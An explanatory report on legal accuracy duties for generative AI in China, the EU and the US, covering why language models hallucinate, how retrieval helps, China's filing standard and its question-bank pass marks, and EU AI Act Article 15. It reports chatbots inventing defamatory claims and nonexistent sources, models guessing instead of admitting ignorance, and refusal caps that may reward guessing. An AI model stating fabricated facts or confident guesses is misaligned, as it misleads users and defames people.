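# Legal requirements for factual accuracy in generative AI in China, the European Union and the United States

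## What an accuracy duty is and why language models break it

An accuracy duty is a legal obligation concerning the truth of information. Some accuracy duties require the facts to be right, some require reasonable care to get them right, and some only forbid a company to claim reliability it cannot prove. Credit bureaus, newspapers and advertisers have had such duties for decades. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, regulators and courts have begun to apply them to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images on request. China, the European Union and the United States have also added their own rules.

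Language models break accuracy duties because they produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or have no support in their sources. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) describe several cases in *Beyond Accuracy*. For example, ChatGPT told a Norwegian user that he had murdered his children. It also put an American law professor on a list of scholars accused of sexual harassment, citing a Washington Post report that does not exist. Legislators have not passed a statute specifically on hallucination. In *Regulating Hallucination Risks in Large Language Models Across Their Lifecycle*, Linyi Xu (2026) found no targeted law in either the EU or China, and Li and colleagues call the American rules a "fragmented patchwork". The duties come instead from laws on other subjects, in which "accuracy" has different meanings.

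### How a model comes to state a falsehood

A language model is a statistical model of text. Its developer splits an enormous collection of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the step, without checking whether the resulting text is true.

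It is tempting to blame the word-by-word procedure, and Li and colleagues do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, disagree: people also produce one word at a time. On their account the trouble starts with fitting a model to a body of text at all, and it would remain if every sentence in that text were true. Their proof turns writing into sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them plausible but false, and count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The model's errors in writing then have a floor:

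*error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − v/e − δ*

Here *v/e* is the number of valid answers to a question divided by the number of wrong ones, and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text. Both are usually small. A question about a birthday has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, and ordinary training pushes *δ* towards zero. A model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones will therefore write false birthdays.

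Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't follow any pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after this first stage of training. It will get Einstein's right because that date appears so often in the text. Models state wrong birthdays confidently because they learn the form of the statement far better than the fact. A model may have been trained on thousands of obituaries but only a single mention of one person's date of birth.

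Developers then train the raw model a second time to make it a helpful assistant. They could also use this stage to teach it abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting that it does not know, but they succeed only in part. Human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, according to the review of causes in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), and most tests of models give no credit for "I don't know". In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) put 350 short questions to several models, some about invented artworks and papers and some about real but obscure ones. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but guessed about the obscure ones. This is probably because obscure things leave just enough trace in the training text to make a guess worthwhile, which also applies to a local doctor or a small firm.

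A provider, the company that develops a system or offers it under its own name, can eliminate hallucination only by making its model refuse most of what people want to ask. Ziwei Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can match the correct answer on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a system that never errs, by giving it a fixed list of questions and answers plus a calculator and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer as an error, while Kalai and colleagues accept an admission of ignorance.

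The best models of late 2026 recall many facts but still guess. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, the top scorer, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) is 67, which implies a wrong answer to roughly one question in eight. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon guesses far less. Of the questions it doesn't get right, it answers only 4% wrongly and declines or half-answers the others. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, ranks third on that measure, so a model does not need to recall many facts to avoid guessing.

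### What looking things up does and does not cure

Most chatbots can now search the web or a database before they answer, a process called retrieval. Software adds the documents it finds to the model's input. The model can then use facts that were missing from its training text, and the reader has a source to check.

Web search helps a good deal, but unevenly. Fan and colleagues built a deliberately hard test of 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each followed by further questions in the same conversation. Outside programming, they counted a claim as hallucinated if its cited source did not exist or did not support it. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, hallucinated in 60.0% of cases without web search and in 30.2% with it. On legal questions, however, GPT-5.2-thinking did no better with search (35.6%) than without it (33.5%).

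After retrieval, most of the remaining errors are claims that the cited source does not support. On the research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims were still not supported by the source they cited. For GPT-5.2-thinking, the figure was 51.6%. These errors are harder to notice because a reader who clicks the link and finds a real paper on the right topic will probably not check whether it supports the claim.

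Language models sometimes cite web pages that do not exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested 53,090 web addresses cited by ten systems. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, so they had probably never existed. The share was higher for agents that write long research reports (10.7%) than for chatbots with search (4.8%). This fault is easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models an 83-line program for checking links, the share of confirmed dead addresses in their answers fell below 1%. The program does not check whether a live page supports the claim it is cited for.

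The choice of model affects accuracy as much as search does. In August 2025 OpenAI compared its models on everyday ChatGPT conversations, all with browsing switched on. Its chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows major errors in 22.0% of answers from the older o3 and 4.8% of those from GPT-5-thinking. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported error rates about 60% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant on prompts the company had picked for their difficulty. Error rates are falling quickly, but a lower rate does not show whether a particular statement is true.

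### Four things that laws call accuracy

In this fictional example, a patient asks a chatbot about a local cardiologist who has a spotless record. The chatbot replies, "Dr Maren Oldewick lost her medical licence in 2019 for falsifying patient records."

In one sense, accuracy means *making true statements to users*. Chinese rules on generated content, the US government's purchasing rules for AI and most private lawsuits start from this meaning. The sentence is clearly inaccurate in this sense.

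European data protection law requires *correct personal data*, meaning correct information about an identifiable living person. The sentence breaks this requirement too, and Dr Oldewick can demand its correction or erasure whether or not any patient believed it. Data protection law would not cover a false sentence about the dose of a heart drug, even though it would mislead the same patient, perhaps fatally.

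A third sense is a system's *measured success rate at a task*, which the European Data Protection Supervisor calls "statistical accuracy". Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems, which are AI systems in uses that the Act lists as needing strict controls, such as hiring or credit scoring. A general chatbot answering a patient is not a high-risk system. The article would apply if a hospital used the system to rank job applicants, including Dr Oldewick, but only from 2 December 2027, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties. Even then, the false sentence would be weak evidence of a breach, because a system that is right 97 times in 100 still makes three errors.

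Finally, US consumer law requires *honest advertising of that rate*. The sentence alone does not break this rule. If the provider advertises "99% accuracy on medical professionals", one error is consistent with the claim. But the advertisement is unlawful if the provider never ran a test to support the figure, even if nobody ever finds an error.

These senses can conflict. A chatbot that refuses to discuss any doctor makes no false statements about Dr Oldewick, but it scores poorly on a test of questions about doctors. A provider that raises the score by making the model answer more often may defame more people.

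Li and colleagues object that this is too narrow. A chatbot could mislead readers without saying anything false, for example by saying that a patient once sued Dr Oldewick but leaving out that the patient lost. They also argue that a system that is usually right encourages blind trust, so its remaining errors do more harm, which they call the "accuracy paradox". The first point seems right. The second depends on how readers behave as error rates fall, which is an empirical question. Neither point justifies tolerating false statements, and Li and colleagues do not claim that it does. They want further safeguards alongside accuracy.

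### Who must do what, and who pays

Lawyers distinguish a *duty of result*, which requires an outcome such as true output, from a *duty of conduct*, which requires suitable measures. The sentence about Dr Oldewick by itself breaches a duty of result, but the provider may still have met a duty of conduct if it took the measures the law expects. China moved from a duty of result towards a duty of conduct within months. The April 2023 draft of its rules, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, required providers to be able to "ensure" the veracity and accuracy of training data. The final Interim Measures of July 2023 require effective steps to improve them.

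Because of how language models work, a strict duty of result for an open-ended chatbot comes close to requiring it to refuse to answer. A duty of conduct avoids this but raises the harder question of which measures are suitable. The answer changes as fixes become easier to implement. Once 83 lines of code can remove nearly all dead links, a provider will struggle to justify leaving them in.

A second distinction is between two kinds of liability for harm. Under *fault liability*, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. *Strict liability* for a defective product does not require proof of carelessness, but the injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused a loss. It is unclear whether one wrong answer makes a chatbot "defective". The question will soon matter more in Europe, where a revised directive treats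 software as a product if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026.

Enforcement can also come before launch or after harm. China checks services before launch through its *filing* procedure, in which the internet regulator registers a public service after an assessment. Such a check can only test a sample of answers. A model that errs once in 10,000 answers has about a 90% chance of passing a 1,000-question test without a mistake, and will then give about 10,000 false answers in every 100 million. A lawsuit after harm deals with the specific sentence that caused it, but only if the victim learns of the sentence, can prove it and can afford to sue.

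The law must also settle whom to sue or inspect, because the provider is often not the organisation that the public deals with. A *deployer* uses someone else's AI system in its own work, as a clinic does when it puts a chatbot it has bought on its website. The provider can retrain the model, while the deployer knows the setting and can check answers or limit which questions are allowed. Customers will usually blame the deployer. When a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after flying, he took the airline to a tribunal. Data protection law instead places its duties on the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to process personal data, which may be the provider, the deployer or both.

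| Regime | Who owes the duty | What it covers | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Providers of public services | Steps to make output and training data accurate | Internet regulator | Refused filing, suspension, fines |
| EU AI Act | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Appropriate success rate at the task | Provider, then national authorities | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
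| EU data protection law | Controllers | Correct personal data | Data protection authorities, courts | Correction orders, damages, fines up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| US consumer law | Companies that advertise AI products | Proof for accuracy claims | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | Orders, refunds, penalties |
| US federal purchasing | Vendors of language models to agencies | Truthful answers, as a contract term | Purchasing agency | Loss of the contract |
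| Private lawsuits | Providers or deployers | Harm from a false statement | Courts | Damages |

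## Getting a chatbot approved in China

Of the three jurisdictions, only China requires a company to go through an official procedure before it opens a general chatbot to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, runs the procedure. The agency mainly controls online content, and its chatbot tests reflect this, dealing at length with subversion, obscenity and discrimination and only briefly with factual errors.

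### From "true and accurate" to "effective measures"

The regulator initially proposed, in Article 4 of its April 2023 draft, the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, that generated content "shall be true and accurate". No language model could have complied, because a single factual error would have broken the rule. When a provider or a user found an unlawful answer, Article 15 would have given the provider three months to retrain the model, or take a similar step, to prevent the answer from recurring. A provider that refused to correct a breach, or committed a serious one, would have faced suspension and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,500).

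The final text, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (July 2023), dropped the wording on truth, the three-month deadline and the fine. Article 4(5) requires providers to take "effective measures", suited to the type of service, to increase the accuracy and reliability of generated content. A company that offers medical answers should therefore do more than one that offers bedtime stories. Penalties come from older statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those statutes have no provision, Article 21 allows the authorities to issue warnings, public criticism and correction orders. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious.

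The draft had banned "false information" whether or not it did any harm. The final text still bans some falsehoods. Article 4(1) forbids a chatbot from inventing an earthquake, which would be "fake and harmful information". Article 4(4) forbids it from falsely reporting that a doctor has lost her licence, because that damages her reputation, and probably from doubling the safe dose of a heart drug, because that endangers health. Neither prohibition depends on how hard the provider tried to prevent the error, so on their face both are duties of result. An error such as the wrong year for the opening of a bridge falls only under Article 4(5).

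Harm also determines what a provider must do once it learns of an error. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers "illegal content" must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model by retraining or similar means, and report it to the authorities. These duties would apply to the sentence about Dr Oldewick but probably not to the one about the bridge. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so it would struggle to defend itself by arguing that the model only repeated what was on the web.

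### Who has to file, and where

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and make a filing. The phrase is broad enough to cover almost any general-purpose chatbot open to the public. Companies, universities and other bodies that use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public are exempt. A hospital that runs a model only for its own doctors therefore does not have to file, but it would have to if it opened the model to patients across the country and the service could influence public opinion.

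A provider must file its algorithms with the central regulator and its generative AI service with the provincial one (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). For the second filing, the provider applies through its local internet office, and the national regulator completes the procedure. A company that builds an application by directly calling a model that someone else has already filed needs only a local registration. In either case, the company must display the model's name and its filing or registration number in the product.

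Providers had filed 64 generative AI services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports 1,245 filed services and another 955 registered applications as of 31 October 2026. Providers filed 133 services in September and October, a monthly rate about 1.8 times the 2025 average.

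Filing has also become quicker. Companies in Beijing had filed 216 models by February 2026, and officials there announced that they had cut the average wait to two months and were offering applicants one-to-one guidance, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The officials presumably want most applicants to pass. The national notices give the number of successful filings but not the number of rejections, so it is hard to judge how often the procedure keeps a bad product off the market.

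In a case about a chatbot's wrong answer, a court in Hangzhou counted filing as evidence that the provider had taken care. The checks an assessor makes before a service gets its filing number can therefore matter long after launch.

### What the assessor checks

Chatbots are assessed against a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies may in principle ignore. But its stated purposes include supporting filing and registration, so a provider that didn't follow it would have to convince the regulator in some other way. The standard is written for providers, but regulators and outside testing firms can use the same methods.

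About 40 organisations drafted the standard. They include the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, several universities and many of the companies that have to comply with it, such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. Standards bodies elsewhere also rely on industry engineers, who know what a test can measure, but these companies had an interest in pass marks that their products could reach.

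The core of the standard is a list of 31 risks in five groups, labelled A.1 to A.5:

- A.1 covers eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to spreading "false and harmful information".
- A.2 covers nine kinds of discrimination.
- A.3 covers five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property.
- A.4 covers seven violations of other people's rights, including defamation.
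- A.5 covers two failings: content that is grossly inaccurate, and content that is free of gross errors but of no help to the user.

#### Training data

The first checks cover the text, images and other material used to train the model. A provider must sample each source, such as a website or an open dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use the source. It must sample again after collection, and the same limit applies. It must then use keywords, human spot checks or classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, to filter all the remaining data. To check the filtering, the assessor examines at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96% of them must pass. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

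A website full of wrong dates or incorrect chemistry can pass the 5% test, because the standard defines "illegal and unhealthy" mainly by the 29 risks in groups A.1 to A.4, and plain inaccuracy is in A.5. A.1 does include false and harmful information, so a site that invents bank failures could fail the test. It is less clear whether the later spot checks cover inaccuracy. The clause on filtering mentions only illegal and unhealthy information, while the definition of the *qualified rate*, the share of sampled items free of the listed risks, covers all 31.

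Closing this gap would help only a little, since even a model trained only on true sentences hallucinates.

The standard is stricter about annotation, in which people or software add labels and other information to the examples that teach the model its tasks. The provider's rules must guide annotators towards "authenticity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Someone must check a sample of every batch by hand, and if the content is inaccurate, the provider must annotate that batch again. No other part of the standard requires a person to look for plain errors and correct them. However, the standard sets no minimum sample size, and the assessor reads only the provider's rules and the logs of its spot checks.

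#### Answers and refusals

The assessor then tests the model itself. This requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and written criteria for recognising each risk. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank and reads the model's answers. Software marks the answers to a second draw of at least 1,000 questions. The qualified rate, meaning the share of acceptable answers, must reach 90% in both.

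The assessor also tests refusals, using two further banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, covering the 17 risks in A.1 and A.2. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, geography and customs, and on gender, age, occupation and health. The assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. If the assessor draws 300 from each, the model must refuse at least 285 of the questions it should refuse and no more than 15 of those it should answer.

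The upper limit on refusals stops a provider from passing the safety test with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive, but it may also discourage providers from letting a model admit that it doesn't have an answer. Clause 5.2(d) requires the model to answer every question that is not obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to obtain unlawful content, and the standard does not distinguish between refusing to answer and saying "I don't know". If an assessor counts both as refusals, a model that replies "I don't know" to 16 of the 300 permitted questions fails. A good model should be able to answer most of the questions, because the subjects are well documented, but a provider close to the limit has a reason to train its model to guess.

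Specialised services can avoid this problem. The provider of a model for a single field can leave irrelevant subjects out of the bank of permitted questions, as long as the model refuses to discuss them. A chatbot for tax advice, for example, may refuse all questions on the Tang dynasty and so avoid factual errors on that subject. This is probably the most useful option in the standard for a company worried about accuracy.

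| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Does a plain factual error count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each data source | Random sample, no size set | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy | Only if false and harmful |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items per type of data | 96% | Unclear |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% | Unclear |
| Answers to risk questions | 1,000 by hand, 1,000 by software | 90% in each | Only if gross |
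| Forbidden questions | 300 | At least 95% refused | No |
| Permitted questions | 300 | At most 5% refused | No |
| Measures to improve accuracy | Provider's documents | Documents describe such measures | No, because nobody tests an answer |

### How little accuracy weighs in the result

Under the accuracy duty in clause 5.2(b) of the standard, a provider must use technical measures to make answers fit what the user meant, bring them closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", and reduce errors. To check compliance, the assessor confirms that the provider's internal rules cover accuracy and that its technical documents describe measures to improve it.

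The measures do not have to work. Web search helps some models far more than others, but a provider could presumably meet the requirement by describing its use of search, even if its model gained nothing from search.

Accuracy also enters the 1,000-question test, through group A.5, but it carries very little weight there. The question bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in A.1 and A.2, and at least 20 on each of the other 14:

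*17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130*

Only 40 of these questions concern the two risks in A.5. The other 870 questions needed to reach 2,000 can be about any of the risks. If the assessor adds none of them to A.5, a random draw of 1,000 will contain about 20 questions on inaccurate or unhelpful answers:

*1,000 × 40 / 2,000 = 20*

A model that fails all 20 and makes no other mistakes scores 98%, well above the pass mark of 90%. If all 40 questions were drawn and the model failed every one, it would still score 96%. Only half of the A.5 questions need to be about inaccuracy, and the rest can be about unhelpful answers.

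A sample of a thousand questions is large enough to separate good models from bad ones on the 31 risks taken together. A model that fails 12% of such questions has about a 3% chance of passing, while one that fails 8% has about a 99% chance. But ten questions on inaccuracy are far too few, because a model that makes a gross error in one answer out of ten still has a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

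An assessor can test accuracy much more strictly under the same rules. If all 870 spare questions went to A.5, the draw would contain about 455 A.5 questions, and a model that failed them all would fail the test. The standard doesn't require this, and a provider that assesses itself has little reason to make its own test harder.

The marking is lenient too. An answer fails under A.5 only if it is "grossly inconsistent" with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception. Recommending bleach for a fever would fail, but a wrong date of birth, an invented court case or a slightly wrong interest rate probably would not, because most people have no view on these matters. Yet models get these kinds of facts wrong most often. False statements about people are a partial exception. The sentence about Dr Oldewick would count as defamation under A.4, which also has a minimum of 20 questions.

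Group A.5 is aimed at services where errors are especially dangerous, such as medical information, psychological counselling and financial information. The minimum for a medical chatbot is still 20 questions per risk, the same as for any other chatbot. Clause 6.1(b) requires these services to have protective measures suited to the level of risk, but the assessor again looks for them in the provider's technical documents.

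A separate pass mark for accuracy would fix most of this. The standard already has separate marks for refusals, so a model cannot make up for excessive refusals with good scores elsewhere. It has no such protection against a model whose answers are polite and patriotic but inaccurate.

Regulators can ask for more than the standard requires. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, a provider must explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors on request and give them the necessary technical and data support. An inspector could use this power to ask for the error rate before and after the provider introduced web search. A provider that has kept such figures can use them to show that its measures were "effective", the word used in Article 4(5), which it could not do with only a description of its search system.

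After approval, the provider must still accept complaints, employ people to monitor the service, update its question banks at least once a month and repeat its safety assessment after important changes to the model. These duties could reveal errors that tests before launch missed. However, the standard's translators at Georgetown University say it is "unclear" how enforceable its stricter parts are while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

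### What the regulator has punished

The regulator's published penalties are mostly for skipped procedures, missing labels and forbidden content. In 2025, for example, officials in Shanghai found that several generative AI platforms had not carried out the required security assessment and had produced pornographic and violent content. Some had to suspend their services during a review, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

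Labelling became a second target after new rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* (2025) explains that providers must add both explicit labels, which people can notice, and implicit labels, which are stored in the file's metadata. In February 2026 the authorities announced that they had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026).

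On 28 April the regulator acted against three products of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok: the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and the website Jimeng AI. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) lists the Interim Measures among the rules they broke. Reuters reported that officials summoned the companies, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the people responsible, but gave no details of the penalties. Labels may make readers more careful by showing them that a machine produced an answer, but a provider that correctly labels a false answer still meets the labelling rules.

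The regulator then began a larger campaign against the misuse of AI. Its first phase targeted unfiled models, weak content filters, missing labels and *data poisoning* (planting bad material in the data that AI systems use). By early July officials had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and had withdrawn nine open-source datasets, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Of these targets, data poisoning is the most relevant to accuracy because a chatbot may repeat planted falsehoods, although this is a different problem from hallucination.

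The second phase dealt with false information from people who used AI to deceive others. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) describes accounts that published fake disaster scenes and rescue footage, invented news stories and used digital avatars in misleading advertisements. By early September, officials and platforms had removed more than 5.6 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts. The report also names several AI products that had broken the rules by offering chatbot characters with pornographic content and other material harmful to children.

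Later that month the regulator published ten typical cases on network security, data protection and AI, reproduced in Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026). Two involved generative AI. A company in Sichuan had offered a chat and image service without labels or a proper security assessment, and officials ordered the service offline. A company in Jiangsu had run two websites that passed users' questions on to several other companies' models, also without an assessment. Officials warned the company and ordered it to correct the breach.

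No provider in these published cases was punished just because its chatbot got a fact wrong. This does not prove that it never happens. The regulator selects the cases it publishes, the totals cover millions of items that nobody has described individually, and local officials may tell a company to fix an error without announcing it. But providers can still learn a good deal from these cases about what the regulator is likely to punish, because officials chose them as warnings.

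The law probably explains much of the pattern. An official can establish in minutes that a website has no filing number or that an image has no label. To punish a wrong answer about a bridge, the official would have to show that the provider had failed to take effective measures, and the standard does not specify how effective they must be. Harmful falsehoods are easier to punish because the Interim Measures prohibit them outright. Yet the regulator's published examples of false information come from account holders who set out to deceive, and it may well see such deception as the more urgent problem.

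### Who decides what is accurate

The reference to "mainstream perception" in Clause 5.2(b) arguably lets the state decide what is true. A widely held belief can be false, and a government that controls the press strongly influences which beliefs are widely held. The standard doesn't name any reference works or expert bodies that could settle a dispute, so in practice the people who write the marking criteria will settle it, and a cautious company will adopt the official view.

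Other parts of the standard make this worry more serious. Under A.1, an answer that harms "the national image" fails, with no exception for true answers. A false answer that harms nobody will usually pass. The question bank must contain at least 400 questions on A.1 and at least 20 on gross inaccuracy. A model also cannot refuse every sensitive question, because the questions it must answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". Researchers have tested how Chinese models handle such questions.

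The standard's wording still has some merit. Testing accuracy requires reference answers, and for drug doses, boiling points and the rules of arithmetic, the accepted view is nearly always the best source available. An assessor cannot repeat the clinical trials behind a drug dose, for example. The standard also lists common scientific knowledge first, and A.5 penalises only gross departures from it, which leaves room for a chatbot to report a serious minority opinion.

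Deleting the two words would also do little for free discussion in China. The political restrictions come from A.1, which would still apply if Clause 5.2(b) referred only to science. People who object to censorship should direct most of their criticism at A.1.

Judging accuracy by "mainstream perception" could itself do harm in fields where knowledge is changing. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two Australian researchers, argued correctly that a bacterium was usually responsible. A chatbot that followed mainstream perception at that time would have given patients the wrong explanation, while the correct one would have looked inaccurate to an assessor. The wording "the best available evidence" would work just as well for drug doses, and it would let a provider defend an unpopular answer with the research behind it.

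## Meeting the accuracy rules of the EU AI Act and Digital Services Act

In the European Union, a provider's duties depend mainly on what its system is for, whereas China puts nearly every public chatbot through the same procedure. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has one article on accuracy (Article 15), which applies only to high-risk systems. Providers of other systems have looser duties under the rest of the Act. The largest online platforms and search engines have further duties under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA).

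### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

Article 6 makes a system high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as scoring exams, judging creditworthiness or recruiting staff. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example. A system is also high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device that an outside body must approve before sale.

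Whether a system is high-risk depends on its *intended purpose*, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that sells a chatbot for answering questions and drafting emails has not chosen a use in Annex III, so Article 15 does not apply, however many wrong answers the chatbot gives. But if the company advertised the chatbot as a tool for diagnosing disease, medical device law would probably cover it, which could make it high-risk.

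A provider whose system falls under Annex III may still avoid the high-risk duties. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only sort incoming documents by type. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work, so software that ranks job applicants does not qualify. A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before launch and register the system. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus, shortened the registration form but kept both duties.

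### What Article 15 requires

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout their life, but it does not define accuracy or set a minimum figure.

Other provisions make the duty a little more definite. Article 8 refers to the state of the art, so an error rate that was acceptable in 2024 may be too high in 2028. Under Article 9(8), the provider must test the system before launch against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, so it may not run several tests and then count only the one with the best result. In the technical documentation required by Annex IV, the provider must explain why its metrics suit the system and report accuracy both overall and for particular groups of people.

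The duty to stay accurate matters because a system can become less accurate while its own code stays the same. A tool trained on the CVs of 2025 may misjudge those of 2029, when job titles and qualifications have changed. If the tool runs on another company's language model, that company may replace the model with a version that makes different mistakes. Article 72 therefore requires the provider to collect performance data after launch under a written monitoring plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

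Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe the circumstances that could lower accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs on specific groups. A good declaration for a screening tool might read like this invented one:

*On 4,000 past applications for nursing jobs, the tool agreed with a panel of recruiters in 91% of cases. For applicants who trained outside the EU, it agreed in 84%. We have not tested it on scanned or handwritten documents.*

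These instructions are mainly for the deployer, such as the hospital that buys the tool. But the provider must also upload them to a public EU database, except for systems in law enforcement, migration and border control. A rejected applicant or a journalist will therefore be able to look up the figure.

### Who assesses the system, and what a breach costs

Providers assess their own systems for nearly all the uses in Annex III. Under Article 43, the provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. No official or outside tester has to review the system's answers before launch. An independent *notified body* takes part only for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside approval. China's procedure is stricter in this respect.

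Most official checks happen after a system is on the market. National market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and order corrections. The Digital Omnibus made the AI Office, a department of the Commission, solely responsible for supervising most systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, and for supervising systems built into very large platforms and search engines. The office can inspect premises, order a company to give it access to a system and impose daily penalties until the company complies.

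The maximum fine for breaching Article 15 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extended this relief to somewhat larger companies. Giving an authority incorrect information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, so a provider that exaggerates its test results to an inspector risks a second fine.

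### The timetable

Article 15 does not apply yet. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the uses in Annex III, but the Omnibus postponed it by 16 months because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. The dates below come from the Omnibus and from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

| Date | What begins to apply |
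|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of output from generative systems launched before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including Article 15, for uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products |
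| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

A screening tool for private employers that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. One lawful sale before that date exempts every later copy of the same type and model. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then change the design as little as possible. But tools built on language models may not stay exempt for long, because replacing the underlying model would arguably be a significant change.

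### How far the accuracy standard has got

The Act leaves technical detail to *harmonised standards*, which CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets it has a *presumption of conformity*. Public authorities then have to prove that the system does not comply, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Accuracy is one of ten subjects on which the Commission has requested standards.

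The standards bodies missed their first two deadlines, in April and August 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on any draft that did well in its *enquiry*, the stage at which national members vote and comment. But the draft quality management standard failed to win the required majorities and attracted 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The standard came out in 2026, and in October of that year the European Parliament's researchers counted it as the only finished harmonised standard.

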